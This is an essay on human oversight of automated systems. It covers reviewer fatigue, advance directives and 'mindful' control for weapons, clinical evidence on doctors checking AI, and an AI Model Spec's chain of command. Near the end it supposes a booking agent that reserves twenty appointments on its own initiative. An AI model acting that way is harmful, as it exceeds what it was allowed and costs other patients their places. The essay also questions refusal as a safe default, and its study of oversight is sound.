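Even a manageable number of requests can wear people down. Suppose an engineer receives 60 requests a day and one in 500 is dangerous. On average, more than eight working days pass between dangerous requests, and in that time the engineer is right to approve everything. Reading each request carefully takes effort and almost never changes the decision, so people gradually stop doing it. This approval fatigue can develop even in a conscientious person who started with plenty of time.

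For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests that an organisation can require reviewers to write a reason before they approve or reject. Because both answers then take the same effort, this avoids the bias of medical software that requires an explanation only from doctors who disagree. It also takes more time. If writing a reason brought each review in the OpenAI example to three minutes, 500 people would have to be reviewing at any moment.

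### Deciding in advance: "meaningful human command"

One response is to do the thinking before the system starts. Devitt proposes "meaningful human command", in which a commander directs an autonomous system through an "advance control directive" written beforehand. The idea is modelled on advance care directives in medicine. Patients have used these since the 1970s to refuse treatments, such as tube feeding or resuscitation, that they might later be unable to refuse in person.

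The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators, using simulations that run at a speed people can follow. They would slow down the simulation of a cyber defence that acts in milliseconds so that they could examine each decision, and speed up the simulation of an underwater drone that takes weeks to cross the ocean, because people lose attention when almost nothing happens. The directive would state which missions the system may carry out and in what conditions, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for which functions, and what records the system must keep.

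Devitt argues here only that a justified autonomous weapon should have such a directive, not that any particular weapon is justified. The less controversial examples are robots that search for trapped miners, torpedoes sent to disable a ship, and automatic cyber defences.

The medical precedent is less encouraging than it sounds. Devitt acknowledges ample evidence that advance care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and real situations differ from those discussed. The reply is that a machine, unlike a patient, can be restricted to a few functions and will not change its mind. That makes the machine more predictable, but the battlefield can still change as quickly as a patient's condition. The two kinds of directive also differ in authority. A patient's directive deserves respect because it concerns the patient's own body,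 while a commander's mostly affects other people, who had no part in writing it.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) use the same phrase for a looser arrangement. They start from "mission command", the practice in many Western armies of telling subordinates what to achieve and leaving them to decide how. The commander states the purpose and desired end state and outlines the method, and the machine acts on its own within those bounds. They argue that direct human control cancels the advantage of a machine that decides faster than the enemy, and that it fails when the enemy jams the radio link.

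Both arguments are strong for fast combat over unreliable communications, but the comparison with human subordinates is doubtful on Hepworth and colleagues' own evidence. They assess whether each principle of mission command can apply to machines, and answer "no" for mutual trust and "yes and no" for shared understanding, the commander's intent, orders and disciplined initiative. An officer can leave the method to a lieutenant largely because the lieutenant understands what the order is for and will notice when carrying it out would defeat that purpose. Hepworth and colleagues also say that a chain of responsibility always exists because people make the decisions that lead to deployment, but people can make those decisions without any of them understanding what the machine will do.

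Both forms of command give up the chance to respond to unforeseen events. The loss is smaller under Devitt's directive because the commander has to work through particular situations and set limits for each. The nearest equivalent for AI agents is the spending ceiling that Terminal 3 sets before each payroll run. A ceiling like this would be much less useful for an agent investigating an open-ended research question.

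### Slower decisions: "mindful" control

In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons* (2026), the journalist and researcher Arthur Holland Michel argues that "meaningful" control has come to mean having control mechanisms in place, such as a chain of command and an off switch that nobody ever touches. He would replace it with "mindful" control, in which the user is attentive, undistracted and aware of their own biases and tiredness. Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute has suggested a similar change, to "meaningful human deliberation".

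The standard would apply to all military AI, including decision-support systems that fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. An interface could partly enforce it. For example, it might block approval until the user had confirmed through other sources that no civilians were near the target. After an incident, investigators would ask whether the user had paid attention, trusted the software uncritically or dismissed it blindly.

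Holland Michel writes that it is "impossible to rush a mindful act". This is the appeal of mindful control, but it also makes it slow. A targeting office could accept the delay, because it can approve fewer targets. The crew of a ship under missile attack cannot, and would have to do its mindful thinking when it chose the automatic mode, which brings back the problem of deciding in advance. An army in a hard fight will also be under pressure to remove any step that slows it down.

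He calls the standard measurable, but attention is hard to measure. A required cross-check would show that the officer consulted another source, but the officer could still have done it mechanically.

### When nobody answers

A third approach is to make the system wait. IMDA's rule of refusing by default when no supervisor can be reached also applies to new actions that no approval policy covers. This removes the incentive to approve an action hastily to prevent something worse, because the action is already blocked if nobody responds. A company also cannot obtain permission by overloading its reviewers.

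A system that refuses to act when no operator is available leaves work unfinished, which is often acceptable. A payment, for example, can usually wait until Monday. But refusal is a safe default only when doing nothing is safe. If the operator is absent, a defensive weapon that waits lets the missile through, and a surgical robot that waits lets the patient bleed.

Even in an office, refusal can harm the person whose request is refused. Cigna's process in effect refused by default, because a claim whose codes did not match was denied unless somebody appealed. The company saved money each time nobody looked, so it had little reason to provide more reviewers. Denial by default works best when the organisation that must supply the reviewers is also harmed by the delay. A company whose AI agents are idle while they wait for approval will soon find someone to review their requests, although it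 may prefer to loosen their permissions.

### What response times can show

Organisations can also track response times and rejection rates, as IMDA suggests, and look for reviewers whose pattern differs sharply from everyone else's. Very short response times may indicate fatigue or automation bias, and a low rejection rate may indicate rubber-stamping.

Such figures can prove that no review took place more easily than they can prove that one did. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so Cigna's average is strong evidence that files were not reviewed, whatever the company's rules required. But a reviewer who takes three minutes to respond might have spent them thinking carefully or doing something else. If managers set a minimum time, reviewers can leave the request open until it has passed. Some requests need only a few seconds, and a low rejection rate is expected if the agent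 is usually right.

Measuring review speed also doesn't reduce the workload. An organisation usually learns that its reviewers are hurrying after the actions have gone through, and the measurement helps only if someone then reduces the number of requests or adds staff. The same data can also be used to press reviewers to work faster. Cigna's medical directors received a monthly spreadsheet showing how fast they had cleared their PXDX cases.

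## Whether a human check improves the outcome

A reviewer with plenty of time can still make the result worse by rejecting a correct recommendation. Demands for human control often assume that a person's judgement makes the outcome safer and that restraining the machine is the cautious choice. The best evidence on both assumptions comes from medicine, where researchers can count the errors.

### Holding fire and withholding treatment

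For a weapon, restraint is usually the safe default, with missile defence the main exception. If a strike does not happen, the people near the target stay alive and the commander can often attack later, but nobody can undo a mistaken strike. The law of war also favours restraint, requiring an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian to treat them as one.

It is less clear that human judgement prevents mistaken strikes. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, gives two examples in her 2019 essay *Lethal autonomous weapons*. In 1994 American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq, who had little time to decide, mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One government investigation found that 130 human errors contributed to the accident. In 1999 the US Air Force bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three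 journalists. The CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the review process missed the mistake even though the strike was planned in advance.

In medicine, doing nothing isn't a safe default. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) examined 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice. Specialists rated thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37 per cent of the cases, while following an AI system's advice would have risked it in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent, depending on the system.

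More than 80 per cent of the AI systems' severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test the patient needed. A doctor who only vetoes dangerous suggestions would leave all of these errors in place, because correcting them requires noticing what the system left out.

### Doctors, AI and both together

A doctor working with an AI may do better than the doctor alone but worse than the AI alone, so whether a human check helps depends on the comparison. Three experiments allow both comparisons, although each measured something different.

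| Experiment | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses in simulated consultations, September 2026 | 65% | about 64% | 75% |
| Multiple-choice questions on skin disease, August 2026 | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% |
| Reasoning scores on written cases, with GPT-4 | 74% | 92% | 76% |

In the newest study, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), doctors and AI did better together than either did alone. The AI's suggestion was right in 89 of the 140 consultations in which doctors saw it, which is about as accurate as an unaided doctor. Doctors and the AI seem to have made partly different mistakes, so each could correct some of the other's.

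In the skin-disease experiment reported in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), the AI was much more accurate than the physicians. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions, saw the AI's answer with its sources, and could then change their own. The AI's answer was right in 644 of the 736 decisions. The physicians kept a correct answer in 31 of the 92 decisions where the AI was wrong, but finished with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 where it was right. They therefore made 36 more errors than they would have made by accepting every AI answer.

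That comparison probably makes the AI look better than it is, because the questions came from public collections that may have been in the model's training data. On open-ended questions about newly published cases, a version of the system built on a model from the same family was right only 62 per cent of the time.

The GPT-4 result comes from a trial by Goh and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews in detail. Fifty doctors worked through difficult written cases, some with the model and some without it. Those with the model scored only slightly better, a difference that could easily be due to chance, even though the model alone scored far higher than either group.

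Later trials have found more benefit from combining physicians with AI. Wu and colleagues gave 101 American physicians six cases each and let them use GPT-5.4 on some and only conventional resources on others. The physicians did better with the AI but still scored below many AI systems working alone, often because they left out useful recommendations from the AI. Wu and colleagues calculate that if the physicians had included these, the combined answers would have been better than both the physicians' and the AI's. In another 2026 trial, by Everett and colleagues, doctors improved whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but they did not clearly outperform the AI alone, according to *AI Consilium* (2026).

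Much of this pattern arises because a check helps only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce. Suppose a reviewer corrects half of an AI's errors and replaces 5 per cent of its correct answers with wrong ones. If the AI is wrong in 200 of 1,000 cases, the reviewer corrects 100 errors and introduces 40, a net reduction of 60. If a better AI is wrong in only 50 cases, the same reviewer corrects 25 errors and introduces about 48, a net increase of about 23.

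The average scores in these trials count every error equally, but errors differ in severity. Amoroso and Tamburrini wanted a human fail-safe for weapons because machines sometimes make bizarre mistakes that any person would notice. A reviewer who makes a few routine answers worse may still be worth having if they reliably stop the worst errors, and average scores can't show whether reviewers do that.

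### When the AI is wrong

The best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology, by Dratsch and colleagues, tested whether people catch a machine's errors. As Sánchez describes it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, and each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

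| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. However, the AI was fictitious, its error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. The experiment therefore shows that bad advice can mislead specialists, but not how often it does so at work.

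Experience may protect people better from AI errors in other tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed brain scans with and without an AI, which raised false alarms on some of them. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 false-alarm scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times.

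An AI that fails to flag something can mislead people too. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. Their median detection rate for cancers the AI had missed fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. The study was small and used deliberately difficult images, but it suggests that readers treat the absence of a mark as evidence that a scan is clear.

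Showing an AI's sources may help people catch its mistakes, but Chanda and colleagues found that it also made the mistakes more convincing. When the AI was wrong and a physician had started with the right answer, the physician kept it in 23 of 25 decisions if none of the cited sources seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The numbers are small, but the difference is very large. Apparent support also made physicians much more willing to accept correct advice, so hiding the sources would have a drawback too.

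Training does not reliably stop physicians from being misled by wrong AI advice. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, and those who received deliberately flawed suggestions still reasoned less accurately than those who didn't. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped a little. In a different experiment, wrong advice did about as much damage when physicians believed it came from a human expert as when they believed it came from an AI, so some of what people call automation bias may just be the ordinary way people take advice.

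Many of the doctors' errors that look like blind trust in an AI would have happened anyway, because the same patients are difficult for both doctors and the AI. In the simulated consultations, doctors who saw a wrong AI suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 cases. When the AI ran in the background and doctors couldn't see its suggestions, they still made its mistake in 19 of 47 cases. The difference was not statistically significant.

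Rosenbacke and colleagues call it a "false confirmation" error when a clinician and an AI are both wrong and their agreement reassures the clinician. Omeljančiuk and colleagues report that Rosenbacke's team puts these errors at 5 to 30 per cent of clinical decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the AI are. For example, if a doctor is wrong on 20 per cent of yes-or-no questions, the AI is wrong on 25 per cent, and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on 5 per cent. The figure will be higher if they tend to be wrong about the same patients. The power to override the AI doesn't help in these cases, because the doctor agrees with it and sees no reason to use that power.

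Rosenbacke and colleagues commented on an earlier experiment, and its researchers agreed with most of their points in a reply. The physicians who performed best without AI made 26 wrong diagnoses unaided and 38 with its help. Physicians also often made the opposite error of not accepting the AI's correct diagnosis. Of the 359 cases in which the AI was right and the physician disagreed, 170 still ended in a wrong diagnosis. Adding explanations to the AI's output reduced that number only to 160.

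### Where to put the radiologists

If human checks help in some cases and do harm in others, a hospital can try to use them where they help. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this method or to one in which an AI scored each scan for risk. The score determined whether one or two radiologists read the scan, and the AI also marked suspicious areas for them. The AI method reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent and found 29 per cent more cancers, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

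Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) followed the women for two years, because a screening programme can find more cancers and still miss dangerous ones. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* reports that doctors diagnosed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women between screenings with the AI method and 1.76 with the standard one. That difference may be chance, but the result rules out an increase of 20 per cent or more, the limit the researchers had set in advance. Screening detected 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without, and the rate of false alarms was the same.

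This trial is the strongest evidence here that less human checking can be safe, but it is quite specific. At least one radiologist still read every scan, so the trial doesn't support removing radiologists. It also can't separate the effect of sorting the scans from that of marking them, and it did not measure deaths or the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when people make the final decision. The study used past scans of 50,000 women in London and replaced the second of two human readers with Google's AI. Where the AI and the first reader disagreed, a pair of human readers decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. At one of the two screening centres, pairs also reviewed cases where the AI and the first reader had both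 recommended a recall.

The pairs removed most of the false alarms, raising the share of women without cancer who would have avoided a recall from 88.2 to 96.8 per cent. That spared roughly 3,900 women an unnecessary and probably frightening appointment. But the pairs also overruled the AI in 93 cases where the woman had cancer or would soon be diagnosed with it. In 80 of these, ordinary screening had missed the cancer, which was found later through symptoms or at the next screening. For cancers that appeared between screenings, the proportion caught fell from 32.4 to 8.8 per cent.

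In 36 of the 84 overruled cases where experts had established the cancer's location, the AI had failed to mark it correctly, so the readers had little on the image to support the alarm. Even so, the final decisions were about as accurate as those of two human readers. The human check removed most of the AI's false alarms, but also most of its advantage in finding cancers early.

### Whether doctors lose their skill

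A human check also depends on a skill that using AI might weaken. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps during colonoscopies. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648.

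Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, describes several weaknesses in the study. The earlier and later groups of patients differed, and the published article does not fully explain how the researchers selected them. It also does not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. However, the later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, and this difference makes the fall harder to dismiss.

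A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they used the AI and 27.2 per cent after it was removed. Inexperienced doctors did better while they had the AI, but their results afterwards did not differ significantly from those at the start.

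The Norwegian trial is somewhat more convincing because it followed the same doctors through planned phases, but a few of them did very few examinations in the last phase, and the results do not rule out a modest loss. The Polish doctors had AI for some patients and not for others during the same months, so they may have relaxed on the days without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors knew they no longer had it. Hospitals that plan to rely on doctors when the AI fails have reason to keep measuring how well those doctors do without it.

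### What the human is for

Several legal scholars think lawmakers add people to automated systems without asking any of these questions. In 2022 Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. The policies may also do harm, because a nominal human check makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable. Green wanted agencies to adopt an algorithm only after producing evidence that their form of oversight works.

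Green and Amba Kak describe a more basic problem in an earlier article, which Davidovic cites. Governments and companies often buy these systems to do things people can't, such as finding patterns in enormous amounts of data, and then ask people to judge whether the systems did them properly.

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argued that the law should specify which job the human is there to do. A person might be there to correct errors, take over in an emergency, slow the process down, treat the affected person with dignity, or take responsibility. These jobs need different people and different working conditions. Someone who corrects errors needs expertise and information, while someone who slows the process down needs protection from managers who want speed. A human and a machine together can have the weaknesses of both as easily as the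 strengths, but lawmakers who don't specify the human's job tend to expect only the strengths.

Davidovic would reply that accuracy is only one of the five purposes of control. A family may want a doctor to decide with them about ending life support even if a program could predict the outcome better. The purpose also affects what the person exercising control needs to know. Someone there for safety may only need to know how the system commonly fails, whereas someone who takes responsibility for a decision needs enough explanation to have a justified belief about it.

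This is a good defence of human checks kept for dignity or responsibility. It does not defend a check that an institution has justified as a safety measure but that turns out to increase errors. If the skin-disease questions had involved real patients, a hospital that kept the physicians' final say for the sake of responsibility would still have accepted 36 extra errors in 736 decisions. That might be the right choice, but the hospital should know the number, and presumably its patients should too.

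### Reviewing work one could not have done

Unlike the doctors in these experiments, users of AI agents often have no training in the work they are checking. IMDA warns, for example, that users may lack the engineering knowledge to review code produced by "vibe coding", in which someone describes a program in ordinary language and an agent writes it. IMDA gives no figures for how often such users miss errors.

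The medical evidence suggests that human reviewers would miss many errors. AI has helped doctors more in screening than in open-ended diagnosis. Sánchez suggests this may be because a radiologist can check a mark on a scan by looking at that spot, while checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation, but if it is right, people can usefully review work beyond their own ability only when a correct result is easier to recognise than to produce.

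Some AI agents' work is hard for users to check. A user who cannot read code can see whether a sign-up form now accepts long surnames, but won't see that it also stores passwords without protection, just as a doctor may not notice that an AI failed to recommend a test. Such a user has to rely on signs like a confident summary or a list of sources, and Chanda and colleagues showed that apparent support can mislead even specialists. A company can catch some of these faults with automated tests, but only the ones somebody thought to test for.

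A low override rate, meaning that reviewers rarely reject or change what an agent proposes, can come from a good agent or careless reviewers.

| | Good agent, careful reviewer | Poor agent, careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions proposed | 10 | 100 |
| Harmful actions rejected | 9 | 10 |
| Harmless actions rejected | 1 | 0 |
| **Override rate** | **1%** | **1%** |
| Harmful actions that go ahead | 1 | 90 |

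Both companies have the same rate, but one has 90 times as many harmful actions as the other. Comparing reviewers with their colleagues, as IMDA recommends, would reveal a careless reviewer only if the colleagues were more careful. A high rate would not prove much either, since the British screening readers often overruled the AI and were sometimes wrong to do so.

To tell the companies apart, somebody has to find out which actions were harmful. One way is to plant known errors among the requests that would do no damage if approved. Of 20 planted errors, the careful reviewer would reject about 18 and the careless one about 2. Another way is to have an expert audit a random sample of approved actions. In a sample of 100, the expert would find about nine harmful ones at the second company and usually none at the first. Both methods need someone who can recognise a harmful action, so a company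 with no such person on its staff can't use the override rate, or much else, to show that its reviewers are doing any good.

### Certifying the system instead

Cummings would have people do most of their work before the system is used. She considers it unrealistic to expect good decisions from people under stress with too much information, and calls meaningful human control of autonomous weapons "an illusory concept". She proposes "meaningful human certification" instead. A senior decision-maker would certify that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. Separately, the manufacturer and the military would prove through rigorous testing that the weapon identifies and attacks such targets better than a human would in similar circumstances.

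She thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets this standard for fixed, well-mapped targets such as buildings and bridges. In 2019 she did not think any weapon that relied on machine learning to recognise moving targets came close. But she argues that if one ever met the standard, commanders would be obliged to use it. She would also end American manufacturers' legal protection from claims over battlefield accidents, so that those who vouch for a weapon have something to lose.

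Certification can catch failures that no individual reviewer could see. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. Sánchez reports that when researchers compared its predictions with the records of 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Doctors had seen the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not work out either figure.

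The proposal has serious limits, some of which Cummings admits. Engineers don't know how to predict when image-recognition software will fail in new circumstances, and an enemy will try to create those circumstances. A better weapon would not have saved the embassy in Belgrade, because the bomb was already guided by GPS and people had given it the wrong coordinates. Certifying the target is itself a human check and can fail like any other.

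It is hard to decide what to certify for AI agents. An eye-screening program does one narrow job, which a trial can test. An agent that takes on any office task has no comparable set of test cases, and its developer may change the underlying model next month. A certificate would therefore have to cover a particular version doing a particular kind of work.

A hospital or company that intends to keep a human reviewer would also have to test the reviewer. Testing the machine alone would give the wrong result. GPT-4, for example, scored 92 per cent by itself, but doctors using it scored 76 per cent. The useful test compares the machine alone, the person alone and the two together on the same cases. Researchers used this comparison to find that the doctors were not gaining from the AI.

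## Whose values the system should follow

A person can direct a system towards good use only if somebody has decided what good use is. Comparing a human reviewer with a machine also requires an agreed measure of a good result. Breast screening has one, because a woman either has cancer or does not. There is no such measure for whether a woman with cancer should accept months of chemotherapy for a slightly better chance of survival.

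Participants in the weapons debate could mostly take for granted whose values a system should follow. The law of armed conflict determines whom a military may attack and with what precautions, and the commander's intent determines which lawful attacks serve the operation. Nobody expects states to consult enemy soldiers about their preferences, though states do disagree about how to interpret the law.

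### A soldier's freedom to hold fire

Even in war, the law leaves part of the decision open. When George Orwell was fighting in the Spanish Civil War, an enemy soldier jumped out of a trench and ran along the top of it, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. The laws of war would have allowed Orwell to shoot, but he did not, partly because the man was holding up his trousers. Orwell wrote that a man in that state "is visibly a fellow-creature, similar to yourself".

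The philosopher Michael Walzer retold the story in *Just and Unjust Wars*, and it is central to an argument by the legal scholars Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*. They assume that an autonomous weapon could obey the law of war as well as soldiers do, or better. They still want a human who can intervene in the targeting decision during the attack, for these reasons:

1. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them.
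2. A soldier can therefore spare a lawful target, whether out of pity, principle or whim.
3. An autonomous weapon attacks whatever meets its criteria, and nobody can have a change of heart at the last moment.
4. The possibility of a different outcome is part of human dignity, both for the soldier, who can step outside a military role, and for the target, who can still hope.
5. Without that possibility, militaries might use all the force the law allows, against every lawful target, all the time.

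The main objection is that soldiers also use their freedom badly. Fear, anger and cruelty lead some of them to kill people they have no right to kill. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that anyone who counts soldiers' acts of compassion must also count the times they intentionally kill civilians. In an invented example, soldiers in a hundred engagements would spare five enemy fighters and unlawfully kill eight civilians, while a machine would spare no fighters and kill two civilians by mistake. Using soldiers instead of the machine would then save five fighters, but six more civilians would die.

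Shany and Shereshevsky reply that choice matters in itself, whatever emotion drives it. This avoids Heller's objection but makes the argument less attractive. If a choice made on a whim counts, so does the choice of a soldier who spares some enemies and shoots others out of prejudice, and it is hard to see how that respects anyone's dignity. Shany and Shereshevsky also concede that their argument might be outweighed if a machine greatly reduced suffering, and they say the argument only makes using such a machine harder to justify. A weapon programmed to hold back where the law would let it fire would weaken their case too, although its restraint would still be programmed. They see few signs that states plan to build such a weapon.

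The worry about total force is probably stronger than the appeal to dignity, because it doesn't depend on soldiers' motives. But a commander could partly address this worry by giving the weapon a shorter list of permitted targets. The argument from choice is also weaker when the attacker never sees the target, as with the F-16 pilot bombing through cloud, and it carries hardly any weight when the target is an incoming missile.

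Shany and Shereshevsky think decision support raises less of a problem for dignity than autonomous weapons do, presumably because a person can still refuse. That is true in principle, but an officer who spends 20 seconds on each name on a list won't notice anything like the trousers.

### How software can impose values on patients

In medicine, the person affected by the decision has a recognised say in it. In *Computer knows best*, the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall (2019) worried that software could take away that say without anyone intending it. She used the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that ranked treatments for cancer patients.

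Any ranking of treatments needs a measure of what makes one better than another. It might be length of survival, freedom from side effects, or some mixture of the two, and medical evidence alone can't determine the mixture. McDougall worries that the value judgements in a program that ranks treatments may be both fixed and covert. The program would then apply the same priorities to every patient, and the doctor and patient might take its ranking for a medical fact and never discuss the priorities behind it. Medicine could slip back into paternalism, with experts deciding what is good for the patient, including some who have never met her.

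McDougall called for making such programs "value-flexible" rather than keeping them out of hospitals. They would respond to each patient's own goals and help doctors discuss those goals. Such software might even improve on current practice, because doctors also have unstated priorities, and a program that includes questions about values would make those priorities explicit.

An earlier defence of Watson was that it never made the decision. In 2016 S. P. Somashekhar, an oncologist who had compared its recommendations with those of doctors at an Indian hospital, distinguished between what can be done and what should be done for a patient. He said in ecancer's *IBM Watson for Oncology shows high degree of concordance with physician recommendations* that the choice would always belong to the treating oncologist and the patient. Formally the choice is theirs, but a patient can exercise her part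 in it only if she knows that Watson's ranking depends on priorities she might not share. High agreement between Watson and doctors doesn't help her learn this, because the doctors may have the same priorities as the program.

### Two patients with the same diagnosis

A doctor writing on IBM's health blog described a patient who wanted the best treatment that would not cause hair loss or nausea. Her daughter's wedding was the following month, and nothing mattered more to her than enjoying it.

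Imagine two women with the same cancer, at the same stage and in the same general health. Treatment A gives each of them an 82 per cent chance of being alive in five years, with five months of severe side effects. Treatment B gives a 78 per cent chance, with one month of side effects. A program ranks the treatments with this formula:

score = five-year survival in per cent − (w × months of severe side effects)

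The weight w is how many percentage points of survival someone would give up to avoid one month of side effects. The first woman has young children and would put up with almost anything to improve her chances. The second, whose daughter is about to marry, cares much more about the coming months.

| Whose weight | w | Score of A | Score of B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program's default | 0.5 | 79.5 | 77.5 | A |
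| The first woman | 0.2 | 81.0 | 77.8 | A |
| The second woman | 2.0 | 72.0 | 76.0 | B |

Treatment A ranks higher when w is below 1, and B ranks higher when w is above 1. The two women agree on every medical fact and choose differently, yet both choose correctly. A study that scored decisions by whether they matched the program's choice, or the choice of a panel of specialists who shared its priorities, would record the second woman's decision as an error.

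A value-flexible program would ask each woman what weight the formula should use. That would be an improvement, but few people can put a number on such a trade-off, and their answers may change once treatment begins. The formula also leaves out a third option, starting treatment A after the wedding. If a month's delay carried little risk, this might suit the second woman best. A doctor who asked why she disliked treatment A would probably think of it, but the program could only rank the options its designers had given it.

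### What consent and refusal add

Informed consent gives both women a power that no one in the weapons debate proposed giving to the people targeted. A doctor must explain the proposed treatment, its risks and the alternatives. A competent adult may then refuse, even if every expert involved thinks she is wrong. She can therefore prevent unwanted surgery without relying on the surgeon's mercy, whereas the soldier in Orwell's story survived because Orwell chose to spare him.

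Consent also changes what the person in control needs to know. A commander needs information about the weapon and the target, while a doctor also needs to find out what the patient wants and must tell her enough for her to make an informed choice.

Unlike the right to refuse treatment, a right to refuse AI would let patients object to how a hospital reaches a recommendation, not just to what it recommends. The second woman didn't need such a right, as long as someone told her about treatment B. But another patient may not want software to process her records, or may want a human to consider her case even if the recommendation is somewhat less accurate. The Lithuanian bioethicists would tell such patients about the software but not let them veto it.

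It would be easy to let patients refuse AI where a radiologist could read the scan instead. But a clinic that uses an autonomous eye-screening program because it has no eye doctor may have no alternative to offer. If software sorts the queue for scans, one patient's refusal could affect how long others wait. These are reasons to limit a right to refuse AI, but they don't justify hiding its use from patients.

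One European right comes close. Under Article 22(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, people subject to certain decisions made solely by automated means can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. This lets a patient bring a human into the decision but does not give a general right to keep AI out. The provision may not apply when a doctor reviews the software's advice before deciding, although a court might ask how much the doctor really contributed. In 2023, Hille and colleagues said that how far the provision applies to health AI still had to be discussed.

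Consent has a more basic limit, which is that patients can accept or refuse only what they are offered. The former smoker's neighbour had a risk score just below the clinic's cut-off, so the clinic did not offer her a scan. Her values could have influenced the outcome only if the clinic had consulted patients when it chose the cut-off.

### Who has a claim on an AI agent

At least three groups have a stake in what an AI agent does: the user who gives it a goal, the companies that set its limits, and people who gave it no instructions. Suppose a man asks a booking agent to get him an appointment with a skin specialist as soon as possible. The agent reserves twenty appointments at different clinics so he can take whichever suits him, and plans to cancel the rest the day before. The user is delighted, but nineteen other patients who don't know the agent exists may wait longer.

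OpenAI ranks such claims in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its GPT models to behave. The version of 29 October 2026 has five main values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, supporting human agency, and care. OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

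When instructions conflict, a "chain of command" determines which prevails. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026) sets out the five levels of authority that OpenAI attaches to its rules. OpenAI uses "developer" to mean a business that builds a product on the model, which is closer to a deployer.

| Level of the rule | Who can change or override it |
|---|---|
| Root | Nobody, whatever they say in the conversation |
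| System | OpenAI, for a particular product or age group |
| Developer | The business that builds on the model |
| User | The user, by saying so explicitly |
| Guideline | The user or the business, even implicitly, if the context makes their wish clear |

OpenAI therefore sets the outer limits, businesses direct their products within them, and users direct the work within both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). People outside the conversation have no level of authority, but they do have protections. OpenAI says GPT must never help with certain things, including terrorism, persecution and mass surveillance. Under the value of care, GPT should also consider the people who appear in a task or rely on its results, and follow the relevant social and professional norms.

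This puts the nineteen patients in roughly the position of civilians in war, who have legal protection but no say in the operation. The October version requires "explicit and specific permission" for side effects that harm other people more than social norms allow, so the agent should not reserve twenty appointments on its own initiative. But this protects the patients less than it seems to, because the permission apparently comes from the user, who benefits, rather than from the people harmed.

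The same revision moved the rule on side effects from the root level to the user level. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) regretted this, although an AI model he consulted responded that it made no practical difference, given what users could already do. The rules against serious harm still apply whatever the user permits, so the change matters most for modest harms like the lost appointments, which are probably also the most common.

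### When a user's own wishes conflict

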